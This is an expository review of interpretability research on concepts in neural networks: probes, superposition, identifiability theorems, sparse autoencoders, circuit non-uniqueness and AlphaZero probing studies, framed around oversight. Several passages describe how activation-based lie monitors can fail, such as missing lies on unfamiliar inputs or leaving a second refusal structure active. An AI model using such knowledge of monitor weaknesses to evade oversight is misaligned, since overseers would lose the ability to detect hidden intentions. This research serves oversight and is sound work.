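# Whether Neural Networks Learn Stable, Identifiable and Transferable Concepts, and Whether These Can Be Used for Oversight

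## Concepts inside a neural network and what oversight needs from them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. It exists because engineers design a network's layout and training procedure, but training, rather than a person, sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it. Researchers who look inside a trained network often find something that corresponds to a human idea, such as a threat to the king in a chess program or a lie in a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots). Researchers usually call such an idea a concept, whether or not people have a name for it.

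Much of the interest in these concepts comes from oversight, which means checking what an AI system is doing, and why, well enough to catch and correct bad behaviour. Testing a system's outputs is relatively easy and reveals a lot, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, identifies limits to this approach. Tests cannot uncover an intention that is hidden from the outputs. They can confirm that a capability is present, but not that it is missing, and they give no guarantee for inputs unlike those tested. Concepts inside the network might help overcome these limits if they are reliable enough.

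### Activations and directions

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does some arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, each of 20 layers outputs 256 numbers for every square of the chessboard, or 16,384 per layer. A single number in the list often doesn't correspond to a single concept. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) mentions one that responds to a mix of cats and cars. Researchers therefore look for patterns across the whole list.

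The simplest such pattern is a direction. Suppose that an activation has only two numbers and that the direction for "the king is under threat" is (0.6, 0.8). Researchers read the concept by multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and adding the results, which is called projecting the activation onto the direction. A position with activation (3, 1) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, a serious threat. A position with activation (4, −3) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, no threat, although its entries are larger in magnitude. Researchers can find the direction with a probe, a small classifier or regression whose weights they fit to positions where they know the answer. They can also use the direction to intervene, which means changing the activation. Adding the direction twice to (3, 1) gives (4.2, 2.6), whose projection is 4.6, and researchers can then check whether the network plays as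 though the king were in more danger.

The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks hold concepts in this way. Part of its appeal comes from an old finding about word vectors, the lists of numbers that language systems assign to words. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Such results vary from test to test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on one kind of analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

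The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, is false. The language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those concepts. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a specific model, layer, concept and dataset. The choice of concept alone can change the result. In a network trained on games of Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white, but 99% accurate at telling "my" discs from "yours". *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) also points out that a probe can separate the values of a concept even when there is no consistent direction along which to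 change it.

A layer with 16,384 numbers has room for 16,384 directions at right angles to one another, but a network may need more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra ones by letting directions overlap, which works because few concepts are present at once. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of five directions in a plane, spaced like the points of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring concepts are both present, projecting onto either direction gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the neighbour adds 0.31 of interference. If only one of them is present, projecting onto the other's direction still gives 0.31. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case, with three evenly spaced directions in a plane. A simple decoder that discards negative values recovers each concept exactly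 if it occurs alone. But if all three occur at equal strength, they cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an activation with no concepts present. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since entries with mixed meanings can arise in other ways. It is still the main motivation for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

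### What counts as a concept

Two studies of AlphaZero define "concept" very differently. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), which searches the network for human chess ideas, defines a concept as any function that takes the network's input and returns a number. The researcher chooses the function beforehand. One example returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Another scores how freely the pieces can move. The definition doesn't refer to anything inside the network, so the researcher can compute the correct value for every position. It also allows meaningless concepts, such as the random numbers on which the team trained probes as a control.

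*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study that set out to teach AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters, defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that it helps with some task, as knowing what a beak is helps someone pick out birds. "Unit" means that it is minimal, with nothing irrelevant included. The researchers test a concept by passing it to another agent and checking whether it helps that agent solve a task. This test rules out random numbers but allows ideas that no human has named.

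The definition an overseer needs depends on what they are worried about. An overseer who knows what to look for, such as a lie, can label examples of it and proceed as McGrath's team did. An overseer who worries about what a stronger system has worked out and people have not can't write down a function for it, and needs something closer to the definition of Schut and colleagues. There are then no labels to check a concept against, so the only check is whether it is useful. Their search also assumes that concepts are directions, which they call a strong assumption and which could make them miss some concepts.

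Under either definition, we can't safely conclude that a network has a concept just because a probe can read it. Part of the reason, as McGrath and colleagues point out, is that a layer can lose information about the input but can never add any. Every fact about a chess position is therefore already in the input before the first layer has done anything, just as an encrypted photograph contains all the information in the original. A successful probe shows that some layer has put the fact into a form that a simple model can extract.

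Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets a stricter standard. A part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active when the concept applies and if removing or altering it eliminates or changes the concept's contribution to the prediction. Many well-known findings do poorly on the second condition. In one image classifier, researchers matched up to 37 units to "airplane", but removing units that seemed to represent concepts lowered performance on a class by only about 8% on average, with one extreme case of 50%. These figures are for single units. Directions spread over a whole layer may do better, but the second condition applies to them too. *Use and usability* (2026) argues similarly from neuroscience that if one brain area holds information but never makes it available to the rest of the system, that information explains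 nothing about behaviour and may not count as a representation.

Räz worries that specifying a concept by showing instances of it leaves its meaning open. Where a person sees a plane, the network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and every picture in the set fits both interpretations. Similarly, Freiesleben notes that if basketballs are the only orange things in the dataset, the direction for "basketball" may be the direction for "orange". Räz recommends looking for the same concept with several independent methods, which raises confidence but doesn't settle the question. The problem is considerably smaller in chess. A rule determines for any legal position whether a player has two bishops of opposite colours, so researchers can build positions that fit one interpretation but not the other.

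### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind built AlphaZero to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without using human games. Its network has two outputs for each position. The policy head gives a probability for each possible move, and the value head gives the expected result of the game. A tree search explores lines of play from the current position, using the policy head to choose which moves to explore and the value head to score the positions it reaches. It then selects a move based on those scores.

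The network's parameters start as random numbers. The program plays against itself, and the version that McGrath and colleagues studied ran 800 simulations before each move. This search improves on the network's initial predictions, so the resulting games are slightly better than the ones the network has already learned from. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves that the search chose and the results of the games, and the program uses the improved network to generate new games. Their training run lasted a million steps.

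*Chessformer* (2026) describes Leela Chess Zero as an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Leela learns by the same loop. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the policy head learns to match how often the search visited each move, and the value head learns to match the final outcome. The project's guide, *Alphazero Primer*, explains that Leela long used the same type of network as AlphaZero and later switched to a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its policy head covers 1,862 conceivable moves. A recent version, BT4, treats the 64 squares as a sequence, much as a language model treats text, and has 15 layers with 1,024 numbers per square. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, playing from its policy head without search, won all five games against a human rated above 2100.

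Self-play training is particularly useful for research on concepts because a human chess idea found in AlphaZero cannot have come from human labels or human games. However, most studies examine the network alone, whereas a full chess engine also searches. A concept that shapes the network's initial preference therefore may not determine the move the engine plays.

### Five tests for an overseer

Whether an overseer can rely on a concept depends on five tests: whether the concept is present, whether the network uses it, whether researchers find it again, whether it is the only description that fits, and whether it transfers. Passing one test does not settle the others. Shi and colleagues, who grade such claims on six levels, similarly warn that their levels do not form a chain of logical implications. An example of an overseer is a company that monitors a language model for lies by reading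 one direction in its activations.

Presence is the least demanding requirement. A probe should read the concept on new inputs, and do so better than the same kind of probe fitted to the raw input or to random targets. Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC does not account for how rare lies are. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, a detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers raises about eleven false alarms for every lie it catches. If the concept is absent, the probe's readings are noise, but a failed linear probe does not prove absence. Shi and colleagues show that a network can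 store two rare concepts in a single number so that a nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while a linear one never explains more than half the variation in either.

Researchers must intervene on the network to learn whether it uses the concept. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates a concept being readable in an activation with later layers using it to produce the output. If the lie direction is readable but later layers don't use it, the monitor may work for as long as the direction happens to correlate with lying, but nothing ensures that the correlation will last. The company also couldn't use the direction to correct the network, because turning it down wouldn't stop the lies.

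A concept can be stable across kinds of input, stages of training or seeds, meaning that researchers find it again when one of these changes. If a lie direction is fitted on trivia questions and is not stable across kinds of input, it may miss lies in financial advice, and the company would take the lack of a signal for honesty. If a concept is not stable across stages of training, every update to the model makes the old monitor suspect. A seed is the random starting point of a training run. A concept that appears with one seed and not with another may still be real in the network that has it, but what researchers learn about it applies only to that network, and the overseer cannot count on finding it in the next one.

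A description is identifiable if the data and the assumptions rule out every rival that fits equally well, apart from trivial variants such as a reordering. The shiny tube and the orange basketball are failures of identifiability. In the company's case, the direction might stand for "this is false" or for "most people would dispute this", since both fit the labelled examples. If it stands for the second, the monitor would flag unpopular truths and miss popular falsehoods. Successfully steering the model with the direction does not rule out this ambiguity. Barez and colleagues observe that a direction which turns a model's refusals up or down need not be the only structure that represents refusal, nor a complete account of it. An overseer who suppresses one such structure may leave another active.

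A concept can transfer to another task, another network or a person. For transfer between networks, Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that separately trained models converge on similar algorithms, from a strong claim, that their internal representations converge as well. They find better support for the weak claim. Without transfer between networks, overseers have to investigate each new model from scratch. If a concept doesn't transfer to people, an overseer can receive a warning but won't understand what triggered it. The warning may be enough to justify halting a system, but it gives little help in judging whether the system was right.

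## Mathematical results: when concepts can be recovered uniquely

Statisticians call a model identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of data, so that unlimited data would determine the parameters exactly. In symbols, P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′, where P_θ is the distribution under parameters θ. Neural networks aren't identifiable in this sense, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs. Mathematicians who study networks therefore ask whether the activations are unique, apart from differences they consider trivial.

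*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of identifiability. Let f(x) and f′(x) be the activations for input x from two training runs of a network that reach the same lowest possible error. The activations are identifiable up to a set H of transformations if, for any two such runs, some h in H satisfies ‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε for practically every input, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and ε is a small tolerance. If H contains only reorderings and changes of sign, each entry of the activation in one run matches one entry in the other, up to sign and the tolerance ε, but if H contains every invertible linear map, an entry in one run may be a blend of all the entries in the other.

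This definition, called statistical identifiability, concerns only whether runs agree. Structural identifiability requires the runs to recover the hidden causes u(x) that produced the data, so that ‖h(f(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε. If two runs disagree, at least one has failed to recover these causes, but two runs that agree may both have failed in the same way.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose that an object's size a and brightness b are hidden causes that determine an image g(a, b), and that they are independent standard Gaussians (bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1). Their joint density, exp(−(a² + b²)/2)/2π, depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. Rotating by 45 degrees gives a′ = (a − b)/√2 and b′ = (a + b)/√2, which are also independent standard Gaussians. A function that reverses the rotation and then applies g produces exactly the same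 images from a′ and b′. It is therefore impossible to tell from the images alone, however many there are, whether the hidden causes are size and brightness or these two mixtures of them.

Rotation can be detected with some other distributions. If a and b are uniform between −1 and 1, for example, the pairs fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees produces a diamond. Independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method for separating mixed signals, uses such differences when the causes are not Gaussian and the mixing is linear, but it fails when the mixing is nonlinear. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that for any two or more independent causes with a density, infinitely many transformations preserve the distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one. For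 the square, one such transformation turns each uniform variable into a Gaussian, rotates the pair, and turns each variable back into a uniform one. The new pairs fill the same square just as evenly.

A representation is disentangled if changing one cause changes one entry. By the theorem, a method that disentangles size and brightness must entangle the blends, and no one can tell from the images which pair is real. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this holds even with infinite data. But the theorem covers arbitrary datasets, and real data may have structure that leads some methods to the right answer. Locatello's team looked for this by training more than 12,000 image models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 seeds per setting. Seeds and tuning seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way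 to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. The second finding is more troubling for oversight, because one of the runs might have produced a good decomposition and nobody would know which.

### Environments, chosen concepts and classifiers

Additional datasets in which the causes behave differently can restore uniqueness. Suppose the researcher also collects outdoor images, in which brightness has variance 4. The covariance of the two blends is (Var a − Var b)/2, which is 0 indoors and −1.5 outdoors. The blends are therefore correlated outdoors, while size and brightness are independent in both settings. If the researcher assumes that the true causes are always independent, this rules out the blends. Labels can also restore uniqueness, because sorting images by a label such as time of day creates separate environments.

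Nonlinear mixing requires far more varied data. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) notes that most guarantees for recovering all the hidden variables need at least about as many environments as there are variables. It also matters which variables change together. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method that learns from pairs of texts differing in a few concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method won't recover either one separately, even if the run is repeated, because the data doesn't distinguish them.

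Rajendran's team takes on an easier problem, recovering only the concepts that a researcher has chosen. They treat a simple concept as a direction a in the space of hidden variables Z, so the amount of the concept in an input is a·Z. The researcher collects one general dataset and several filtered ones, such as images of dark red objects. The filtering can be noisy, but the proof assumes the noise is Gaussian. For n concepts, n + 2 datasets are typically enough, however many other variables there are. With 1,000 hidden variables and five chosen concepts, that means about 7 datasets instead of about 1,000. The main condition is that for any two of the concepts, some dataset filters on one and not the other. The amount of each concept in an input is then uniquely determined, up to the order of the concepts, scale and a constant shift.

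On artificial data with two to four concepts, the recovered values explained 94–99% of the variation in the true ones. Using the framework to steer LLaMA, a language model, towards truthful answers raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 25.7% to 29.5%. This experiment doesn't test the theorem, because it assumes that the model represents truth as a direction. The theorem also helps only an overseer who can collect the filtered datasets, which is feasible for lies but not for a concept that the network has learned but people don't know.

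Training a classifier also removes much of the ambiguity. The last hidden layer computes an activation η(x), and the network scores each label y by taking the dot product of η(x) with a vector t(y). The log-ratio of the probabilities of labels y and y₀ is then η(x)·(t(y) − t(y₀)). If a second network assigns the same probabilities, it has the same log-ratios, so η(x)·(t(y) − t(y₀)) = η′(x)·(t′(y) − t′(y₀)) for every input and label. If there are as many linearly independent difference vectors t(y) − t(y₀) as η(x) has entries, solving these equations gives η(x) = Aη′(x) for a fixed matrix A. A language model is a classifier whose labels are the possible next word fragments, so the result also applies to its last hidden layer.

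A linear probe that works on one network therefore has an exact counterpart in the other: if w·η(x) reads a concept, so does (Aᵀw)·η′(x). Individual entries of the representation and the angles between directions remain arbitrary, because A can stretch the space and mix its coordinates. How much this matters depends on the overseer's task. Joshi and colleagues propose that telling two classes apart requires recovery only up to such a map (plus a shift), that steering requires separating the concept's own subspace from the rest, and that editing individual pieces of knowledge requires recovering every entry. They leave open how far these requirements hold in practice.

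For earlier layers, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues show that the ambiguity reduces to a rotation, reflection or shift if the rest of the network roughly preserves distances. If the rest of the network locally stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the tolerance ε is proportional to √(2L + L²), which is zero when L = 0 and rises quickly as L increases. ICA can then remove the rotation. They tested this on a network trained on microscope images of cells, where differences between laboratory batches obscure the biology. Classifiers had to detect whether researchers had edited a given gene in cells from unseen batches. For the gene MTOR, their average AUROC was 0.663 on the raw activations, 0.705 after rescaling and ICA, and 0.679 after rescaling and a random rotation. The gains are small, but a random rotation preserves all the information in the activations, so the axes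 that ICA found did make a difference.

None of this yet shows that networks recover the true causes. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that classifiers recover them up to a linear map, and that one can then undo the map because few causes are present at once. They assume that the data come from hidden features, which they call a "somewhat controversial" assumption. They also assume that the network reaches the best possible solution and that every feature matters for the task. Because of this last assumption, the theory gives an overseer no reason to expect a concept in the activations if it doesn't help the network do its task.

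### Sparse autoencoders as dictionary learning

Klindt's second step, separating concepts that overlap in the activation, is what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts. An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x of N numbers into a code z with K entries, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

z = σ(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b

Here W is a matrix, b is a vector of constants, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The common TopK version of σ keeps only the k largest entries. The columns of D are the dictionary items, each a direction in activation space. Training adjusts W, D and b to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². A typical small SAE has N = 768, K = 4,096 and k = 40, so it describes each activation with 40 items out of 4,096.

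An SAE's decoder is the same as in dictionary learning, the much older problem of finding a set of items that can rebuild every signal in a collection from a few items each. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs back to this work. When the dictionary D is known, finding the code z for a signal x is called sparse coding, which means minimising ‖x − Dz‖ while allowing at most k non-zero entries in z. This is computationally hard in general, and the solution may not be unique.

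Suppose a dictionary contains three items, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and each code can use up to two of them. The activation (1.6, 0.8) is the sum of items 1 and 3, but it is also 1.6 times item 1 plus 0.8 times item 2. Both codes use two items and reconstruct the activation exactly. If item 3 represents a threat to the king, only the first code indicates a threat. Some SAEs add a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, which favors the first code because its sum is 2 and the second's is 2.4. But the penalty would favor the first code whichever one matched what the network was doing.

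*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) turns this into a theorem. It proves that there is a dictionary for which any continuous encoder that uses at most k items can be replaced by another encoder that rebuilds the activations with the same accuracy but picks different items on some inputs. The construction resembles the example, with two pairs of items that span the same plane and can replace each other. The theorem doesn't establish how common such dictionaries are among trained SAEs, but it does imply that comparing two SAEs' dictionaries isn't enough to show that the SAEs describe an input in the same way.

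### When two sparse autoencoders must agree

Their definition of identifiability therefore covers both the dictionary and the codes. Suppose two SAEs, trained independently on unlimited data from the same source, have encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′. The SAE is nearly identifiable if a single matrix Π, which only reorders features and flips their signs, gives ‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost all inputs x and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D. The definition is informative only when the tolerances ε_z and ε_D are small. It does not refer to true concepts, so researchers can check it on real networks by training an SAE twice.

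To guarantee such agreement, the authors adapt a condition from signal processing called the restricted isometry property. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z and some δ below 1, so that decoding roughly preserves length. To see why this makes codes unique, suppose that z and z′ both rebuild x exactly. Then D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ uses at most 2k items, and if the property holds for codes of that size, ‖D(z − z′)‖² is at least (1 − δ)‖z − z′‖². The difference must therefore be zero. In the example, the two codes are (1, 0, 1) and (1.6, 0.8, 0). Their difference is (−0.6, −0.8, 1), which has squared length 2 and decodes to exactly zero, so the property fails.

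Nobody can check the property directly on a realistic dictionary, because there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 items out of 4,096. The paper's approximate version applies only to combinations that occur. For a pair of inputs, it requires the inequality to hold for all codes built from the items active on either input. This is much easier to estimate from samples, and the paper's training penalty pushes the dictionary towards satisfying it. However, the guarantee then covers only the distribution of inputs used in training.

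The theorem also needs assumptions about the data. For every item, there must be two inputs whose active sets have only that item in common. For every pair of items, there must be two inputs with no active items in common, one using the first item and one using the second. This condition, called sufficient richness, excludes items that always appear together, which no method could tell apart. The strengths of the active items must also vary enough to cover all the dimensions those items span. If these conditions hold and the reconstruction error is small enough, the two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, and the difference goes to zero as the error does.

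The proof is geometric. The k items active on an input span a flat patch in activation space. If both SAEs accurately reconstruct the same varied set of activations, each patch of one must lie close to a patch of the other. Two patches that share exactly one item meet in a line along that item's direction. The richness assumption guarantees such a pair for every item, so the dictionaries can be matched item by item and the codes then compared.

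After a conference had accepted the paper, the authors wrote the argument in Lean, a program that checks proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found a mistake. Their original diversity assumption provided a varied batch of inputs that activated the same items in the first SAE, but the proof also needed the batch to share a set of items in the second SAE. They strengthened the assumption, and the theorem holds under the stronger version. Lean has checked the core of the repaired proof, but the step that derives the batch from the new assumption has only a written proof.

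The theorem guarantees that two runs agree but, as the paper states, not that they recover the true concepts. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues prove that stronger guarantee for ordinary autoencoders followed by ICA. Their result requires independent, non-Gaussian causes, perfect reconstruction, and a process that turns causes into data while roughly preserving distances. Their example is a white square that moves across a black image. A small shift changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so the distance between images tracks the distance moved. It is much harder to say what the assumption about distances would mean for honesty in a text, let alone to test it.

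### Several circuits for one small network

The question of uniqueness also applies to explanations of how a network uses its concepts to reach an output. Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that reproduces it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether circuits are unique in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

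The team ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average. The full network has only 18 connections, so the 85 circuits overlap heavily, and the totals overstate the number of distinct explanations.

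A second experiment is harder to dismiss because it used interventions, the usual remedy for weak evidence from probes. The team took two different algorithms for XOR and searched the network for groups of units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the matching change to the activations, and checked that the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so the interventions didn't settle which algorithm the network was running.

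As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so richer tasks may allow fewer interpretations. The team couldn't enumerate the circuits in a large network, but they trained one bigger than the logic-gate networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. That network is still very far from a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in much larger networks, but think somebody would have to show why.

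They also ask whether it matters that more than one explanation fits. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different things but make identical predictions, and having both does no harm. An overseer could similarly accept any explanation that predicts and controls the network. However, an explanation of a network that computes XOR can be checked on all four possible inputs, while nobody can test a language model on every input. Two explanations of a language model may therefore agree on everything tested and disagree about the case that worries the overseer.

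### From theorems to trained networks

Joshi and colleagues think much of the confusion comes from claims that are stronger than their evidence. They sort claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The first rung, association, corresponds to reading a concept with a probe, and the second, intervention, corresponds to changing the activation. An association can mislead because another concept in an earlier layer might drive both the activation and the output. The third rung is for counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular harmful answer would have been a refusal if the activation had been different. Answering these requires further assumptions about what else stays fixed. Even the right type of evidence may fit several explanations because, for example, a direction that controls refusal may blend several concepts.

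In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so it is a better measure of how researchers word their claims than of how often they are wrong.

One objection is that interpretability methods often work without any such guarantee, and that researchers should judge them by results on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over only if the test has ruled out explanations that would pass it but fail elsewhere. A theorem states the assumptions to check, which gives some idea of when a method will fail. This seems right, but some assumptions are much easier to check than others. Researchers can estimate the approximate isometry condition from samples. But Nelson, Fumero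 and colleagues concede that their condition on distances is difficult to test, and nobody can verify that a network has reached the best possible solution.

Where the theorems' conditions can be checked, real networks can fall well short of them. For k = 40, the explicit bound in the SAE proof requires the reconstruction error on every input to stay below 1% of the length of the largest activation, even with an ideal dictionary. The most accurate SAE that Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, had a mean squared error of 0.148 on activations scaled to length 1, which is a typical error of about 38%. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so SAEs that miss them may still agree. Nelson et al.'s modified SAEs do agree more than standard ones in some tests, but the theorem can't explain why.

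The classifier result has a similar gap, because it assumes that two networks assign exactly the same probabilities, and real networks only come close. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues cite work showing that two language models' predictions can be very close by the usual measure while their activations in the last hidden layer are quite different. Predictions that are close by a stricter measure do imply similar activations.

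The impossibility theorems are also easy to over-interpret. Locatello's result shows that unlabelled data can't establish that a network has learned the right concepts, but a particular network may still have learned them. An overseer who wants assurance needs another source for it, such as labels, interventions, or assumptions they are prepared to defend. None of the positive results covers inputs unlike those in training, where a monitor for deception may matter most. A company that relies on one of these theorems would have to recheck the theorem's assumptions whenever its users start asking for something new.

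## Probing studies: which human concepts can be read from game-playing networks

Researchers usually fit a probe to find out whether a particular trained network contains a particular concept, since this cannot be proved mathematically. In board games, a program can label a hundred thousand positions for the probe without any human judgement.

### How a probe is trained and scored

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero with one of the simplest designs. Let z be the activation at some layer, a list of 16,384 numbers, and let c be the true value of a concept in that position. The probe is a weighted sum,

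g(z) = w·z + b

where w holds one weight for each number in the activation and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether the player to move is in check, the probe also applies the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Given N labelled positions, training looks for the w and b that minimise

(1/N) Σₙ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ(Σᵢ |wᵢ| + |b|)

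The first term is the average squared error. The second is a penalty, with strength λ, that makes the probe sparse by driving most of its weights to zero. The network's parameters stay fixed while the probe is trained.

The researchers then score the probe on new positions. For numerical concepts they use r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)²/Σ(c − c̄)², where c is the concept's true value, g is the probe's estimate and c̄ is the average of the true values. For example, if the true values in three positions are 1, 2 and 6 and the probe gives 2, 2 and 5, the squared errors add up to 2. The squared distances from the average, 3, add up to 14, so r² = 1 − 2/14 ≈ 0.86. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always gives the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, they use equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescale the accuracy so that guessing also scores 0.

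A probe with 16,384 weights can fit noise. If it were trained without a penalty on 100,000 random numbers, it would typically explain about 16% of their variation and none of the variation in new ones. Testing on new positions exposes this overfitting, and the penalty reduces it. A more flexible probe, such as a neural network, might also compute the concept itself from the positions of the pieces. Barez and colleagues cite a result that a flexible enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any algorithm the researcher chooses.

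A good score also needs to be compared with controls. One control is to probe the raw input, which shows whether the concept was easy to read before the network processed it. Another is to probe an untrained network. AlphaZero's first layer turns 7,616 input numbers into 16,384, and the extra numbers can help a linear probe even if the network has learned nothing. A third control, training probes to predict random targets, is less informative. In McGrath and colleagues' study, these probes scored zero everywhere, which was almost guaranteed because the team had removed duplicate positions and random targets for some positions can't help predict those for others.

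### AlphaZero

The team took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores positions with a handwritten formula. These included material (the pieces each side has left), mobility, king safety, threats and the total score. The team programmed another 116 concepts themselves, including forks, pins and many features of pawn structure. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they fitted a separate probe for every concept, at every layer and at many points in training. Since the positions stayed the same throughout, any change in a probe's score had to come from the network. The drawback is that human games differ from the games AlphaZero plays against itself.

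For many concepts, probes did poorly at every layer during roughly the first 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, their scores rose quickly with depth and levelled off at around layer 10. From 64,000 steps onwards, probes predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. This is the most impressive case, because the total score combines all the other terms of the formula.

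Some of the rise with depth occurs because each of AlphaZero's convolutions passes information only between neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to trace a bishop's move across the board. When McGrath's team split the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, one pattern in the first layer marked diagonal moves of at most three squares. Probes can therefore detect short captures in earlier layers than long ones.

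AlphaZero's play changed at about the same time as the probe scores. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the policy head went from giving opening moves nearly equal probability to favouring the ones that people play. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games between different versions before seeing the probing results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had a crude understanding of material and that the version at 32,000 steps, which won all 100 games between the two, had a solid one. The team also tried to predict the value head's output from Stockfish's concepts. Material gained weight early, while king safety, mobility and threats became important only from about 32,000 steps. These results make a coincidence less likely, but they don't show that the concepts caused the improvement. The exact timing depends on the training settings, such as how often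 the program updates the network that generates its games.

One of the concepts is whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if the player to move had to pass. Its score kept rising from layer to layer through the whole network. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search.

In well-trained networks, the scores for threats, material and imbalance (a comparison of the mix of pieces on each side) instead peaked in an early layer and then fell steeply. The researchers suggest that later layers either use the information and discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Imbalance also contributed almost nothing to predicting the value head's output, as we would expect if the network had discarded it by then.

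A few concepts scored near zero at every layer and step. Others never scored well, such as the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as their only bishop. Most of these concepts involve pawns, and the probe may have caused the low scores. There are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece, so a probe needs many weights to count them, which the penalty discourages.

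The difference in material between the two sides shows how strong this effect can be. The simplest version is a weighted sum of the input: one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. A linear probe without a sparsity penalty could compute it perfectly from the raw board. The sparse probe did badly on the raw board and succeeded only after training had concentrated the information in fewer numbers. A low score from a sparse probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

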